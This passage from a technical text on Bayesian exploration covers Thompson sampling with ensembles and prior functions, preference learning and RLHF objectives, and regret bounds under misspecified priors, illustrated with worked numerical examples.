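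| Observations n | From the prior draw | From noise on the rewards | Total, equal to the posterior variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| 99 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 0.01 |

Before the agent has tried an action, all the variation in its draws comes from the prior. After many trials, nearly all of it comes from the noise. An agent without the prior draw has no reason to try an unfamiliar action, and one without the noise becomes overconfident about familiar actions.

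Solving the problem again with fresh noise in each round gives exact Thompson sampling. This takes a lot of computation for large models, so designers usually train an ensemble, a fixed number of models that each keep their own perturbations. The agent picks one of these models at random and acts on it.

A small ensemble can fail where exact sampling does not. In the earlier example, with a prior standard deviation of 0.2 on B, each member has only a 0.6% chance of ranking B above A at the start. In an ensemble of 20, there is an 88% chance that no member does. In that case, the agent never tries B, so no member's estimate of B ever changes. With a prior standard deviation of 1, the chance that no member starts with B above A is less than 0.1%.

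### Prior functions in neural networks

A neural network's output is not a weighted sum of fixed features, so its loss is not quadratic and the proof above no longer holds. The designer can still use the recipe, in one of two versions. The first penalises each network's weights for moving away from a random draw. The second freezes a randomly drawn network, called a prior function, adds its output to that of a trainable network, and trains the sum to fit the data. The two versions differ for a neural network but are identical for a linear model, because adding two weighted sums of the same features adds their weights.

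Training makes the ensemble members' predictions agree wherever there are data, and elsewhere their different prior functions keep the predictions different. Osband and colleagues illustrate this with eleven points between −1 and 1, where every target is 0 except the last, which is 5. An ordinary ensemble whose members differ only in their starting weights fits the points and shows almost no uncertainty anywhere. Bootstrapping, the other common approach, trains each member on a different random resample of the data. It produces disagreement to the right, near the unusual point, but almost none to the left, because every resample of zeros contains only zeros. The same problem arises for an agent that has never seen a reward, because resampling its experience cannot produce one.

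Their main experiment used a grid of N rows and N columns. At each step, the agent fell one row and moved left or right. Each move right gave a reward of -0.01/N, and only an agent that moved right at every step reached the reward of 1. The agent had two buttons, and the one that meant "right" varied from cell to cell, so it could not succeed by pressing the same button every time. Every policy except the best earned zero or less, and random exploration needs on the order of 2^N episodes to find the reward of 1.

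They trained ensembles of 20 networks on grids from N = 5 to N = 60, with up to 500,000 episodes and five random seeds. They compared bootstrapping alone, bootstrapping with a penalty on the distance from random starting weights, and bootstrapping with prior functions. All three beat random exploration, but only prior functions worked on large grids, where learning time grew roughly as N³. Results depended heavily on the scale of the prior function but little on the weight of the penalty. Larger ensembles did better at first, but the gains then levelled off. Even a bonus for rarely visited cells, based on exact visit counts, did much worse than prior functions at every strength they tried.

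The second task was to swing up a pole that hung from a cart. The agent received a reward only when the pole was upright, balanced and near the centre, and was penalised 0.1 for moving the cart. Only the ensemble with prior functions earned a positive reward. When the scale of the prior function was small, the agent learned to stay still. When the scale was large, learning took longer because the agent needed more data to outweigh the prior. Osband and colleagues expected agents with large scales to succeed eventually, but they had not by the end of the runs. On the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards can be hundreds of steps apart, they varied the scale over three seeds and again found that prior functions were critical to exploration.

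These results are strong evidence that an agent with sparse rewards needs some source of variety beyond its data, but weaker evidence that the agent samples from a posterior. The networks are nonlinear, the ensemble is small, bootstrapping replaces the Gaussian noise, and the training procedure drops the explicit penalty that the linear proof requires. Osband and colleagues describe the linear result as a sanity check. The program also contains no μ0 or Σ0, so it is hard to say what belief a random network represents. Osband and colleagues leave open which prior functions suit which tasks.

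### Anchored ensembles and the missing noise

Pearce and colleagues keep the penalty on the weights and randomise only its centre. Each network in their ensemble has its own "anchor", a set of weights drawn at random, and its loss penalises distance from that anchor. They add no noise to the targets, because in a neural network such noise affects many interdependent weights in complicated ways.

The anchors then have to supply all the variety. In the example with a single observation, the minimiser is (1 + m)/2, and it has the correct variance of 0.5 only if m has variance 2. For a prior with equal variances, Pearce and colleagues derive the required covariance of the anchors as

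Σ0 + Σ0²Σ_D⁻¹,

where Σ_D is the covariance of the estimate that the data alone would give. For one action with σ² = τ² = 1, this is 1 + n. The anchors would have to spread out as data arrive, which fixed anchors cannot do.

Pearce and colleagues argue that the second term vanishes in wide networks. Designers usually make the prior variance of each weight inversely proportional to the network's width, so Σ0² is inversely proportional to the width squared. Extra weights also overlap in their effects, so the data constrain each one less. Pearce and colleagues conclude that drawing the anchors from the prior itself is enough.

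This argument has a gap, as a linear example shows. Suppose a model has m features that all equal 1, each parameter has prior variance 1/m, and the noise variance is 1. The predicted reward then has prior variance 1. When m is large, a single observation hardly changes the agent's belief about any one parameter, but it halves the variance of the predicted reward to 0.5 because many small changes add up. With anchors drawn from the prior, the variance of the ensemble's prediction is 0.25 for every m, so width alone does not make the method exact.

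In their own tests, the errors tended to be in the opposite direction. On a toy regression problem with networks of 100 units, ensembles of ten came close to two accurate but slow methods of Bayesian inference, though they tended to overstate the variance somewhat. On ten standard regression datasets, ensembles of five outperformed a popular method without anchors where the main uncertainty was about the function itself. On a dataset about yachts, for example, typical error fell from 1.58 to 0.57. Where noise dominated, the method without anchors often gave better probabilities. None of these tests involved an agent choosing its own data.

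In *Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation*, Dwaracherla, Wen and colleagues (2022) prove that in linear regression, an ensemble with neither noise nor a prior perturbation collapses to a single point. They also prove that an ensemble with both, correctly scaled, matches the posterior as the number of members grows. If the noise is left out and only the prior is perturbed, the ensemble's covariance is proportional to Σ_t² instead of the posterior covariance Σ_t. A designer can adjust the scale of the anchors, but a single scale factor cannot correct the covariance in every direction.

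Suppose the agent has tried one action 100 times and another once, with σ² = τ² = 1 for both. The posterior standard deviations are 0.10 and 0.71. If the designer widens the anchors until the ensemble's standard deviation is correct for the second action, it is 0.014 for the first, seven times too small. Learning agents create this imbalance because they take promising actions far more often than others. Dwaracherla and colleagues prove a lower bound on the KL divergence between the posterior and such an ensemble. The bound is zero if the data measure all directions equally well, and it rises as the measurements become more uneven.

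Their experiments compared ensembles without prior functions or bootstrapping, with prior functions only, and with both. On artificial two-class problems, all three predicted single labels about equally well. Prior functions substantially improved joint predictions, where a model assigns a probability to a whole set of labels at once. Joint predictions are a harder test of uncertainty because the model has to represent which of its possible errors would occur together. Bootstrapping gave no further improvement when the researchers tuned the settings for each problem, but it helped when they used one setting for all problems.

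On CIFAR10, a collection of labelled photographs, prior functions helped most with small training sets. Dropping half the images from each ensemble member's training data made the predictions worse. When the researchers corrupted a quarter of the labels in five of the ten classes, so that noise differed between classes, prior functions made almost no difference, but milder bootstrapping helped.

They also ran Thompson sampling on a linear bandit with two features and four actions whose noise levels differed. The ensemble with neither ingredient had by far the highest regret, and the one with both had the lowest. But they chose each agent's settings to minimise its final regret, which a designer cannot do before deployment. The scale of the prior function mattered in the classification tests too, though performance changed little within a broad range. When the scale was zero and there was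 little training data, predictions were close to random guessing.

### The same penalty when the data are choices

For choices between two options, the Bradley–Terry model replaces the squared error with a logistic loss. Let x_i be the features of the option the person chose minus those of the one they rejected. The most probable θ minimises

Σ_i log(1 + exp(−θ·x_i)) + ½(θ − μ0)ᵀΣ0⁻¹(θ − μ0).

The penalty is the same as before, but here it is also needed for the loss to have a minimum when a person always prefers the longer article. In that case, the first term keeps falling as the parameter for length grows.

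The exact posterior has no closed form, but a Gaussian fitted at the minimum often comes close. This is the Laplace approximation. Its mean is the minimiser, and its precision is the curvature of the loss there. Differentiating the logistic term twice gives p_i(1 − p_i)x_i x_iᵀ, where p_i is the probability that the fitted model gives to the choice. The precision is therefore

Σ0⁻¹ + Σ_i p_i(1 − p_i)x_i x_iᵀ.

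A choice between evenly matched options has p = 0.5 and adds xxᵀ/4 to the precision, as much as observing a reward with noise variance 4. If the model gives one option a probability of 95%, the choice adds about as much as a reward with noise variance 21. Unlike in the linear-Gaussian case, the precision depends on the answers and on the prior mean, because both affect p.

The approximation also works less well under a wide prior. Suppose there is one parameter, θ, with prior mean 0, and a person makes a single choice with x = 1, which is evidence that θ is positive.

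| Prior standard deviation | Laplace mean and standard deviation | Exact mean and standard deviation | Probability that θ is negative: Laplace | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40, 0.90 | 0.41, 0.91 | 33% | 32% |
| 10 | 3.4, 4.9 | 7.9, 6.2 | 24% | 5% |

Under the wide prior, the true posterior is close to half of a bell curve, with little probability below zero. A Gaussian is symmetric, so it cannot take that shape. When the person has just rejected an option, Thompson sampling from the Gaussian approximation would pick that option about five times as often as it should.

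The perturbation method also works approximately when the data are choices. A choice has no numerical target to add noise to, so the agent can instead give each comparison a random weight of 0 or 2, as Dwaracherla and colleagues do for labels in their artificial problems, and draw the centre of the penalty from the prior. If the Bradley–Terry model is correct, the random weights add, on average, the amount of variation needed to match the Laplace approximation.

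### Three terms that look alike

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a form of preference learning, is now a standard step in training language models. People choose the response they prefer from each pair, and training adjusts the model's policy, which is the probability it gives to each possible response. Papers on the subject add as many as three extra terms to their objectives, and readers can easily but wrongly assume that all of them are priors.

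| Term | What it acts on | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter penalty, ½(θ − μ0)ᵀΣ0⁻¹(θ − μ0) | The estimate of the reward function | Rewards that were plausible before the data |
| Reference penalty, η·KL(π, π_ref) | The policy | Responses that an earlier version of the model would give |
| Optimistic term, −α·V(θ) | The estimate of the reward function | Rewards under which the best policy would earn a lot |

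Only the parameter penalty expresses a prior over rewards. The reference penalty enters after the agent has estimated the reward r. Training then maximises the expected reward minus η times the KL divergence from a reference policy π_ref, and the solution is

π(response) ∝ π_ref(response) · exp(r(response)/η).

This has the form of Bayes' rule with π_ref in place of the prior, but π_ref is a distribution over responses. Suppose the reference policy gives two responses with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and the second response's reward is higher by 1. The trained policy gives the second response 23% of the time with η = 1, and almost always with η = 0.1. The agent's beliefs about the rewards are the same in both cases.

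Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, makes the distinction harder to see. It solves the formula above for the reward and substitutes the result into the logistic loss to train the policy without a separate reward model. A policy equal to π_ref then corresponds to equal rewards for all responses, as under a prior mean of zero. However, the loss has no term that penalises unequal rewards, so for a pair of responses compared only once, it keeps falling as the implied gap in reward grows.

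The optimistic term does act on the reward estimate, and it pulls towards high values. Take once more the agent with a known reward of 0.5 for A and a prior on B with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.2. Let V be the reward of the better action, leave out any reference penalty, and suppose the agent has no data. It minimises

12.5θ² − α·max(0.5, θ).

If α is below 25, the minimum is at θ = 0 and the agent takes A. If α is 30, the minimum jumps to θ = 1.2 and the agent tries B. With noise variance 1, six rewards averaging 0 are enough to bring the estimate back to 0. So the term encourages exploration until the data outweigh it, but it must be strong enough to overcome a confident prior. With a prior standard deviation of 1, any α above 1 would be enough.

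Mathematically, a fixed optimistic term could count as part of a log-prior, because it depends on θ and not on the data. But it does not describe anyone's beliefs, because designers set its strength to get enough exploration. For example, *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calculates α partly from the number of rounds.

Chen and colleagues point out that the guarantees for earlier optimistic methods require a number of comparisons that grows exponentially with the range of possible rewards. This happens because p(1 − p) is small when a comparison is one-sided. If two responses are better than a third by 8 and 10 units of reward, both beat it more than 99.9% of the time, so comparing them with the third reveals little about which of the two is better.

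They therefore replace V with the predicted probability that the policy's response would beat one from a comparison policy. They periodically replace the comparison policy with the latest trained one, so that the two policies' responses stay closely matched. They prove that, under a linear model of preference probabilities, the number of comparisons grows only polynomially with the reward range, though as its seventh power.

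Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, make the optimism depend on what the agent has already compared. They add a bonus proportional to √(xᵀV_t⁻¹x) to each predicted reward gap, where x is the difference in features and V_t = λI + Σ_i x_i x_iᵀ. This is the bonus of an upper confidence bound rule, with λI acting as the prior precision. The prior therefore enters through the size of the bonus, even though the loss has no parameter penalty. Their regret bound still grows exponentially with the assumed size of θ*, because it uses the smallest possible value of p(1 − p).

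The measured gains from optimism are modest. Both groups trained Llama-3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, for three iterations and judged it on held-out prompts with the same automatic preference model that had guided training. Chen and colleagues report a win rate of 73.3%, against 72.4% for direct preference optimisation without optimism. Zhang and colleagues report 74.1% for their own method, 73.2% for that of Chen and colleagues and 72.5% without optimism, with margins of error of 0.5 to 0.7 points. The win rate of their method fell to 72.2% when α was a tenth of the value they chose, and to 72.4% when it was twice that value. The gains were larger on programming problems, where test cases decided which of two programs was better. There, the method of Zhang and colleagues solved 18.8% of medium-difficulty problems, against 15.2% for the best alternative.

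It is unclear how much of this comes from the mechanism in the theory. Sampling new responses during training is slow, so both papers simplify the optimistic term. The version that Chen and colleagues ran lowers the probability of responses from the comparison policy, while the formula that Zhang and colleagues give for their implementation raises it. Chen and colleagues also note that their version has the side effect of encouraging slightly longer responses.

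## How wrong a prior is, and what that costs

A Gaussian prior can be wrong because its mean is far from the true value, its variance is too small or too large, or its covariance contains false correlations. Any prior, Gaussian or not, can also give the truth zero probability.

The earlier examples quantified the effects of some of these errors one at a time. A general theorem needs a single measure of how wrong a prior is. Researchers have used three: the probability that the prior gives to the truth, its total variation distance from the correct prior, and the KL divergence between the two priors.

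### Wrong about one problem or about many

Suppose a publisher releases thousands of articles, and their average rewards follow a Gaussian distribution with mean 0.3 and standard deviation 0.1. This distribution is the correct prior for an agent to use for each new article. About one article in 740 will still have an average reward above 0.6, and the prior is badly off for that article. If the publisher changed the prior to suit the rare article, the agent would do worse on most of the others.

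Fixed-truth regret measures performance on the one article. Performance on the population is the average of fixed-truth regret over P*, the distribution that problems actually come from. If the agent's prior P is the same as P*, this average is the Bayesian regret in the earlier theorems.

The distinction matters most to a designer who faces only one problem, such as learning what one particular person wants. A theorem about populations then applies only if the designer can treat that person as a draw from a larger group. If P* puts all its probability on the true θ*, its total variation distance from any Gaussian prior is 1 and its KL divergence from that prior is infinite, even if the prior is sensible.

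### The prior probability of the truth

Liu and Li study a single problem in the smallest case that is still interesting. There are two actions, with rewards between 0 and 1, and the agent knows that one of two reward functions is true. Let p be the prior probability of the true one. They prove that the fixed-truth regret of Thompson sampling is at most of order

√(T/p) when p is small, and √((1 − p)T) when p is close to 1.

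They also construct problems where the regret reaches these orders, provided that T is at least 1/p in the first case and 1/(1 − p) in the second. Over 10,000 rounds, the formulas give 1,000 for p = 0.01 and 10 for p = 0.99. These figures show only the trend, because the constants are loose. For small p, the lower bound is √(T/p) divided by about 240, while the upper bound is more than 1,000 times √(T/p).

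The hard problem for small p shows where the formula comes from. Action 1 has a mean reward of ½ + Δ under the true reward function and ½ − Δ under the false one. Action 2 has a mean reward of ½ under both, so its rewards give no evidence about which function is true. Thompson sampling takes action 1 with probability equal to the current posterior probability of the true function, so at first it takes action 1 about once every 1/p rounds. Doubling that probability takes on the order of 1/Δ² trials of action 1, or 1/(pΔ²) rounds, and nearly every one of those rounds loses Δ. Each later doubling takes half as many rounds as the one before, so the total loss stays of order 1/(pΔ).

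The loss also cannot exceed ΔT. A larger Δ lets the agent learn faster but increases the loss from each mistake. The loss is greatest, at about √(T/p), when the two limits are equal. This happens when Δ is about 1/√(pT), so the hardest problem changes with the number of rounds.

When p is close to 1, the hard problem is one in which the agent learns nothing from its usual action. Action 1 has a mean reward of ½ under both reward functions, while action 2 has a mean reward of ½ − Δ under the true function and ½ + Δ under the false one. The agent is nearly right, but it can resolve its remaining doubt only by taking action 2, which is the inferior action.

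#### How belief in the truth moves

The proof of the upper bounds depends on a property of Bayes' rule. If θ* is true, the expected value of 1/posterior(θ*) after the next reward equals its current value. A quantity with this property is called a martingale.

In the earlier example, an action's chance of giving a 1 is equally likely to be 0.8 or 0.2. If 0.8 is true, the inverse of the agent's belief in the truth starts at 1/0.5 = 2. With probability 0.8 the agent sees a 1, its belief rises to 0.8, and the inverse falls to 1.25. With probability 0.2 it sees a 0, its belief falls to 0.2, and the inverse rises to 5. The average inverse after the observation is 0.8 × 1.25 + 0.2 × 5 = 2, the same as before it.

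The general reason is a cancellation. After a reward y, the inverse becomes

Σ_η posterior(η)·likelihood(y given η) / [posterior(θ*)·likelihood(y given θ*)],

where η runs over all the candidate reward functions. Averaging over rewards that θ* generates multiplies each term by the likelihood under θ*, which removes it from the denominator. The remaining likelihoods each sum to one over all possible rewards, which leaves 1/posterior(θ*). This works for any action, so it does not matter how the agent chooses.

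By Markov's inequality, the probability that an agent's belief in the truth ever falls from p to a lower level b is at most b/p. For example, an agent that starts with 1% belief in the truth has at most a one in ten chance of ever dropping to 0.1%. Misleading evidence that arises by chance therefore seldom makes a poor prior much worse. A poor prior does harm mostly because the agent is slow to gather the evidence that would improve it.

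Liu and Li turn this into a regret bound for small p as follows.

1. They set a floor of b = √(p/T)/Δ and a ceiling of 1.5p, and follow the agent until its belief in the truth leaves this range.

2. Inside the range, the logarithm of that belief rises on average by at least bΔ²/16 a round. The belief therefore leaves after at most about 1/(bΔ²) rounds, and the loss until then is of order 1/(bΔ), which equals √(T/p).

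3. The chance of reaching the floor first is at most b/p. Even if the agent then loses Δ in every remaining round, this possibility adds at most (b/p)ΔT to the expected loss, which again equals √(T/p).

4. If the belief reaches the ceiling instead, the argument starts again from 1.5p, where the bound is smaller. The successive losses form a geometric series, so their sum is still of order √(T/p).

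The argument works only if the belief lands near the floor or the ceiling without jumping far past it. Liu and Li therefore assume that no reward is more than s times as likely under one function as under the other. For success rates of 0.6 and 0.4, s is 1.5. Gaussian noise violates this smoothness assumption, because an extreme reward can be any number of times more likely under one mean than under another. The upper bounds grow with s, although Liu and Li suspect this comes from their method of proof. The lower bounds hold without the assumption.

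They also ran simulations of 10,000 rounds with Δ fixed at 0.05 and p between 0.001 and 0.1. Regret rose almost in proportion to √(1/p) with both two and five candidate functions, but for more than two candidates, the best upper bound they could prove is of order √T/p.

Liu and Li compare Thompson sampling with EXP4, a non-Bayesian method that starts with a weight on each candidate and shifts weight towards those that have done well. EXP4's guarantee depends on the true candidate's initial weight in the same way, up to logarithmic factors. They conjecture that no algorithm can improve on Thompson sampling's worst case for any range of p, at least with two actions and two candidates.

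#### Why a small p can be harmless

Suppose each of ten unrelated actions has a success rate of 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1. There are about 10²⁰ possible combinations, so a uniform prior gives the true one a probability of about 10⁻²⁰. Over 10,000 rounds, √(T/p) is then about 10¹², though no agent could lose more than 10,000. In practice, Thompson sampling with a uniform prior does well on such problems, and other researchers have proved strong fixed-truth guarantees for it.

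Many combinations are close to the true one. A reward that is evidence for a success rate of 0.70 is also evidence for 0.69 and 0.71, and most of the combinations close to the true one have the same best action, so the agent can act well long before it has identified the true combination.

The lower bound for large classes is proved on a problem without this help. Liu and Li give every false reward function the same rewards, which reduces the problem to the two-candidate case. They make no assumption about how candidates relate, and they leave structured classes, such as linear reward functions, to future work.

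For a Gaussian prior, the useful measure is the probability near θ*, where the actions and the noise determine how near a value must be. The value of p is useless here because a Gaussian prior gives every individual θ, including the true one, a probability of zero, yet an agent can still learn well from it.

### Total variation distance

Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, consider a population of problems. They focus on short runs. For example, a news site can show a new visitor only a few articles before the visitor leaves, which is too few to correct a bad prior.

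Let ε be the total variation distance between P* and P, and suppose that the best and worst mean rewards in any problem from P* are at most B apart. They prove that the expected total reward of Thompson sampling with the wrong prior differs from its expected total reward with the correct prior by at most

2T²εB.

The bound holds for priors of any shape and any number of actions, whether or not the actions are related. Its benchmark is Thompson sampling with the correct prior, which also makes mistakes while learning, so the bound covers only the additional loss caused by the error in the prior.

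#### The two steps of the proof

The first step compares two agents that face the same population of problems, one with the correct prior and one with the wrong prior. The total variation distance between the distributions of their action and reward histories is at most a sum over rounds. Each round contributes the difference between the two agents' choice probabilities given the same past, averaged over pasts that the agent with the correct prior would generate. Thompson sampling bases each choice on one draw from the posterior, so the agents' choice probabilities differ by no more than their posteriors do.

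The second step is to show that the posteriors differ by at most 2ε on average, however long the agents have been learning. Given θ, the rewards do not depend on the prior, so the joint distributions of θ and the history are still only ε apart. Conditioning on the history adds at most another ε, because the two priors imply slightly different distributions over histories.

The two posteriors can differ much more in a single problem than they do on average. Suppose P* gives 1% probability to a possibility that P excludes. In the 1% of problems where that possibility is true, the posteriors may end up with nothing in common.

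Adding 2ε for each round shows that the two agents' histories are at most 2Tε apart, so their runs can be matched to be identical except with probability at most 2Tε. When the runs differ, the rewards differ by at most B in each of T rounds. The expected total rewards therefore differ by at most 2T²εB. The bound contains T² because the runs can diverge in any of the T rounds, and the agent can then lose reward in up to T rounds.

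#### When the bound says something

With ε = 0.01 and B = 1, the bound is 2 for a run of 10 rounds, in which the agents' rewards could differ by at most 10. For 100 rounds the bound is 200, although the largest possible difference is 100. The bound is uninformative whenever ε exceeds 1/(2T).

This condition is demanding. For two Gaussian priors with the same standard deviation and slightly different means, ε is about 0.4 times the difference between the means, measured in standard deviations. Over 100 rounds, the bound is therefore informative only if the designer sets the prior mean of a single parameter within about 0.0125 standard deviations of the right value. Errors accumulate across parameters. If each of 100 independent parameters has a prior mean that is off by 0.1 standard deviations, ε is already 0.38.

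A Gaussian prior also allows arbitrarily large differences between mean rewards, so no finite B exists. Simchowitz and colleagues prove a second version for this case, which replaces B with the spread of the prior means plus a multiple of the prior standard deviation. That multiple grows slowly with the number of actions and with 1/ε.

Without further assumptions, the quadratic growth is unavoidable. For mean rewards between 0 and 1, Simchowitz and colleagues show that for some pairs of priors, using the wrong one loses about T²ε/2, a quarter of the upper bound. These cases have many more actions than rounds, and an ε far smaller than 1/T. To see where this loss could come from, suppose that in each round the wrong prior has a chance ε of leading the agent into a mistake it never recovers from. A mistake in round t then loses the reward from the remaining T − t rounds, and the expected losses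 add up to about εT²/2.

#### Rules that use several draws

The same proof gives a bound of 2nT²εB for any rule whose choice probabilities change by at most n times as much as the posterior. Simchowitz and colleagues call such rules n-Monte Carlo, because every rule that bases its choice on n posterior draws has this property.

One example is to draw n values of θ and take the action with the highest mean reward under any of them. More draws make the agent more optimistic and make rare values of θ more likely to affect its choice. For this rule, the lower bound also grows in proportion to n.

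The multiplier can be large. A look-ahead rule may use simulation to estimate how much each action's next reward would improve later decisions. With six actions and ten samples at each of two stages of simulation, n is 1,380. Even for a run of ten rounds, the bound is then uninformative unless ε is below about 0.00004. Still, in one experiment with structured problems, Simchowitz and colleagues found that look-ahead could earn substantially more than Thompson sampling.

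The theorem does not cover some rules. For example, a rule might always take a certain action if the prior gives that action any chance of being best. Moving a tiny amount of probability can then completely change the rule's behaviour. The exact greedy and upper confidence bound rules have a milder form of this problem, because a tiny change in the posterior can switch their choice between two actions with almost equal scores.

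### KL divergence

*Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (Cai, Namkoong and colleagues, 2024) bounds prior error for an agent that does not need an explicit prior. The agent uses a sequence model to predict an action's next outcome from earlier outcomes and background information, such as an article's headline. To choose an action, it generates all the outcomes it has not seen, one after another, and takes the action with the best average. This is Thompson sampling if the model's predictions are correct.

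An agent with an explicit but wrong prior is a special case. Suppose there are K unrelated actions, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent models the noise correctly. Let KL be the divergence of the agent's prior for a single action from the correct one, and suppose it is the same for every action. The regret per round, averaged over problems from P*, is then at most

√(K·log K/(2T)) + √(K·KL/2).

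The first term is the ordinary loss from learning and shrinks as T grows. The second is the penalty for the wrong prior and does not depend on T.

If problems came from P, the agent's prior would be correct, and the usual guarantee for Thompson sampling would give the first term of the bound. They actually come from P*, but the agent's average loss per round on any particular problem is the same in both cases and lies between 0 and 1. Replacing P with P* therefore changes the overall average loss by at most the total variation distance between them. Pinsker's inequality limits that distance to √(KL/2), and the KL divergences of K independent actions add up.

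Suppose there are ten actions and the prior mean for each is off by 0.063 standard deviations. The KL divergence is then 0.002 per action, and the penalty is 0.1 per round. After 1,000 rounds, the learning term in the bound is also about 0.1. After 100,000 rounds, it has fallen to about 0.01, while the penalty is still 0.1. The bound becomes uninformative when the KL divergence reaches 2/K, because the penalty alone is then 1.

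#### From T² to T

Leaving out Pinsker's inequality gives a total penalty of εT, or εBT when the mean rewards within each problem differ by at most B. This is far less than the 2T²εB given by Simchowitz and colleagues, even though their lower bound shows that the penalty sometimes does grow with T².

The two results are compatible because they use different benchmarks. The bound with εT measures regret against the best action, so it also includes the regret from learning. With two actions, 100 rounds and ε = 0.01, the regret from learning is at most 8.3 and the εT term is 1, so the bound is 9.3. The bound from Simchowitz and colleagues is 200. With a thousand actions and 100 rounds, however, the learning term is 588, which is more than the agent could lose. Only a comparison with the correct prior can then be informative, and the quadratic lower bound applies to this situation.

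#### Why the penalty lasts

Cai and colleagues attribute the lasting penalty to the way an informative prior reduces exploration. Over T rounds, Thompson sampling with a correct prior takes an action less than once on average if the action's prior probability of being best is below 1/T. This is useful when there are far more articles than opportunities to show them. But if the agent wrongly dismisses an action, it collects no data on that action, so a longer run may not correct the error. They also construct an example in which a slightly misspecified prior keeps the loss per round constant, though they do not claim that their bound is tight in every setting.

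Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) extend the result in *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* to problems in which new information arrives before each choice, such as the features of the current reader. They compare the agent with the best policy it could have fitted if it had seen every outcome. Their penalty is √(2L), where L is the model's excess prediction loss, summed over all actions. This is twice the penalty for the same error without such information. It still does not shrink with T, and they describe it as unavoidable in bandit problems. Their theorem assumes that the agent knows the distribution of readers' features and that the outcomes of different actions are independent given those features.

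Prediction loss is easier to measure than a distance between priors, because a designer can test a model on past outcomes but nobody observes θ* directly. The best achievable loss is usually unknown, so the designer can tell which of two models predicts better, but not how close either comes to that best loss.

Excess prediction loss is also small for some errors that do not matter. Suppose an action's true success rate is always 0.500 and the agent is certain that it is 0.501. The true prior and the agent's prior put all their probability on different values, so their total variation distance is 1 and their KL divergence is infinite. But over a sequence of 1,000 outcomes, the excess prediction loss is only 0.002. The theorem of Cai and colleagues still holds when this smaller number replaces the divergence between the priors.

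### One wrong prior under all three measures

Suppose action A has a known mean reward of 0.5. Action B has a mean reward of 0.9 in 1% of problems and 0.1 in the rest, with rewards of 0 or 1. The agent knows B's two possible means but gives the higher one a probability of only 0.01%. It runs for 1,000 rounds, so it can lose at most 400.

When B is the better action, an agent with the correct prior first tries it after about 100 rounds on average, and an agent with the wrong prior after about 10,000. In 90% of these problems, the agent with the wrong prior never tries B and loses the full 400. Such problems make up 1% of the population, so they add at most 4 to its average loss. In the other 99%, it does slightly better than the agent with the correct prior because it wastes fewer trials on B.

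| Measure | Value | What its theorem gives over 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability of the truth, when B is better | 0.0001 | √(T/p) is about 3,200, so no protection |
| Total variation distance | 0.0099 | 2T²εB is about 7,900, so no protection |
| KL divergence | 0.036 | A penalty of about 135, plus 26 for learning |

The prior probability of the truth shows which problems the agent fails on, but not how rare they are. The total variation distance is small because the wrong prior misplaces less than 1% of the probability, but the bound multiplies this distance by T², which makes it useless here. Using the penalty εBT instead gives 4, the loss calculated above. The KL divergence gives a valid bound that is much too high on average, because it is very sensitive to the hundredfold error in one small probability.

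### What the distances detect

The next table compares the distances for the kinds of error listed at the start. In each row, the parameter's true distribution is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. KL is the divergence in Cai and colleagues' theorem, with the true distribution as its first argument.

| Error | Agent's prior | Total variation distance | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
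| Displaced mean | Mean 1 or −1, standard deviation 1 | 0.38 | 0.5 |
| Too little variance | Mean 0, standard deviation 0.2 | 0.65 | 10.4 |
| Too much variance | Mean 0, standard deviation 5 | 0.65 | 1.1 |
| False correlation | Two unrelated parameters, assumed correlation 0.9 | 0.51 | 3.4 |
| No probability on the truth | All probability on one value | 1 | infinite |

The total variation distance is the same whether the prior is five times too narrow or five times too wide. But the earlier examples with A and B showed that these errors can have very different consequences, and that overconfidence is more dangerous. KL divergence is about nine times larger for the narrow prior. It averages the logarithm of how much the agent underestimates the probability of each possibility, so it grows quickly when the true value is often one the agent considered very unlikely.

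Both distances are the same whether the prior mean is too high or too low by a given amount. An optimistic prior therefore gets the same score as an equally pessimistic one, even though an agent that overrates an action will try it and discover the error. This is a serious limitation for a designer, because the simplest protection against a poor mean is to set it high. The distances also don't account for which actions are available, so an error in a parameter that never affects the choice of action counts as much as one that keeps the agent from finding the best action.

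Both do register false correlations. An experiment by Simchowitz and colleagues suggests that errors in the covariance matter in practice. Each run lasted ten rounds and offered six actions, in two groups of three with strong correlations within each group. An agent that estimated the prior means from earlier runs but assumed no correlations earned much less reward than one with the correct prior. An agent that also estimated the covariance did almost as well as the one with the correct prior. The wrong prior in this experiment left out real correlations, whereas the prior in the table adds a false one.

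### Graceful or sensitive

Simchowitz and colleagues conclude that performance "degrades gracefully" as the prior gets worse, while Liu and Li conclude that Thompson sampling can be quite sensitive to its prior. Both conclusions are correct for what each paper measured.

When T is fixed and the loss is averaged over a population, halving ε halves the bound on the loss, so a small enough error in the prior cannot cause a large average loss. It can still cause a large loss on a single problem. In the example above, the prior misplaced less than 1% of the probability, yet the agent lost as much as it could on the problems where B was better.

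A penalty that never fades is consistent with the classical guarantee that Thompson sampling's loss per round shrinks to zero under any fixed prior that rules nothing out. Cai and colleagues explain that classical guarantees fix the problem and then let the number of rounds, T, grow, while worst-case results choose the hardest problem separately for each T. In those hardest problems, the truth's prior probability can shrink as T increases. For one fixed pair of Gaussian priors with positive variances, the penalty in Cai and colleagues' bound therefore overstates the loss in a long enough run.

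In the first example with A and B, Thompson sampling took about 740 rounds on average to try B, or about a billion rounds when the prior was half as wide. With the wider prior, it has about an even chance of never trying B in 500 rounds, but the delay hardly matters over a million rounds. With the narrower prior, it is unlikely to try B even in a million rounds.

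## When a wrong prior ends exploration for good

Under a Gaussian prior with positive variances, Thompson sampling always has some chance of trying each unrelated action, so it eventually corrects a mistake, even if that takes a billion rounds. Other agents never correct their mistakes, including some that follow better rules than the greedy one and many whose priors gave the truth a positive probability.

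### An optimal agent can stop learning

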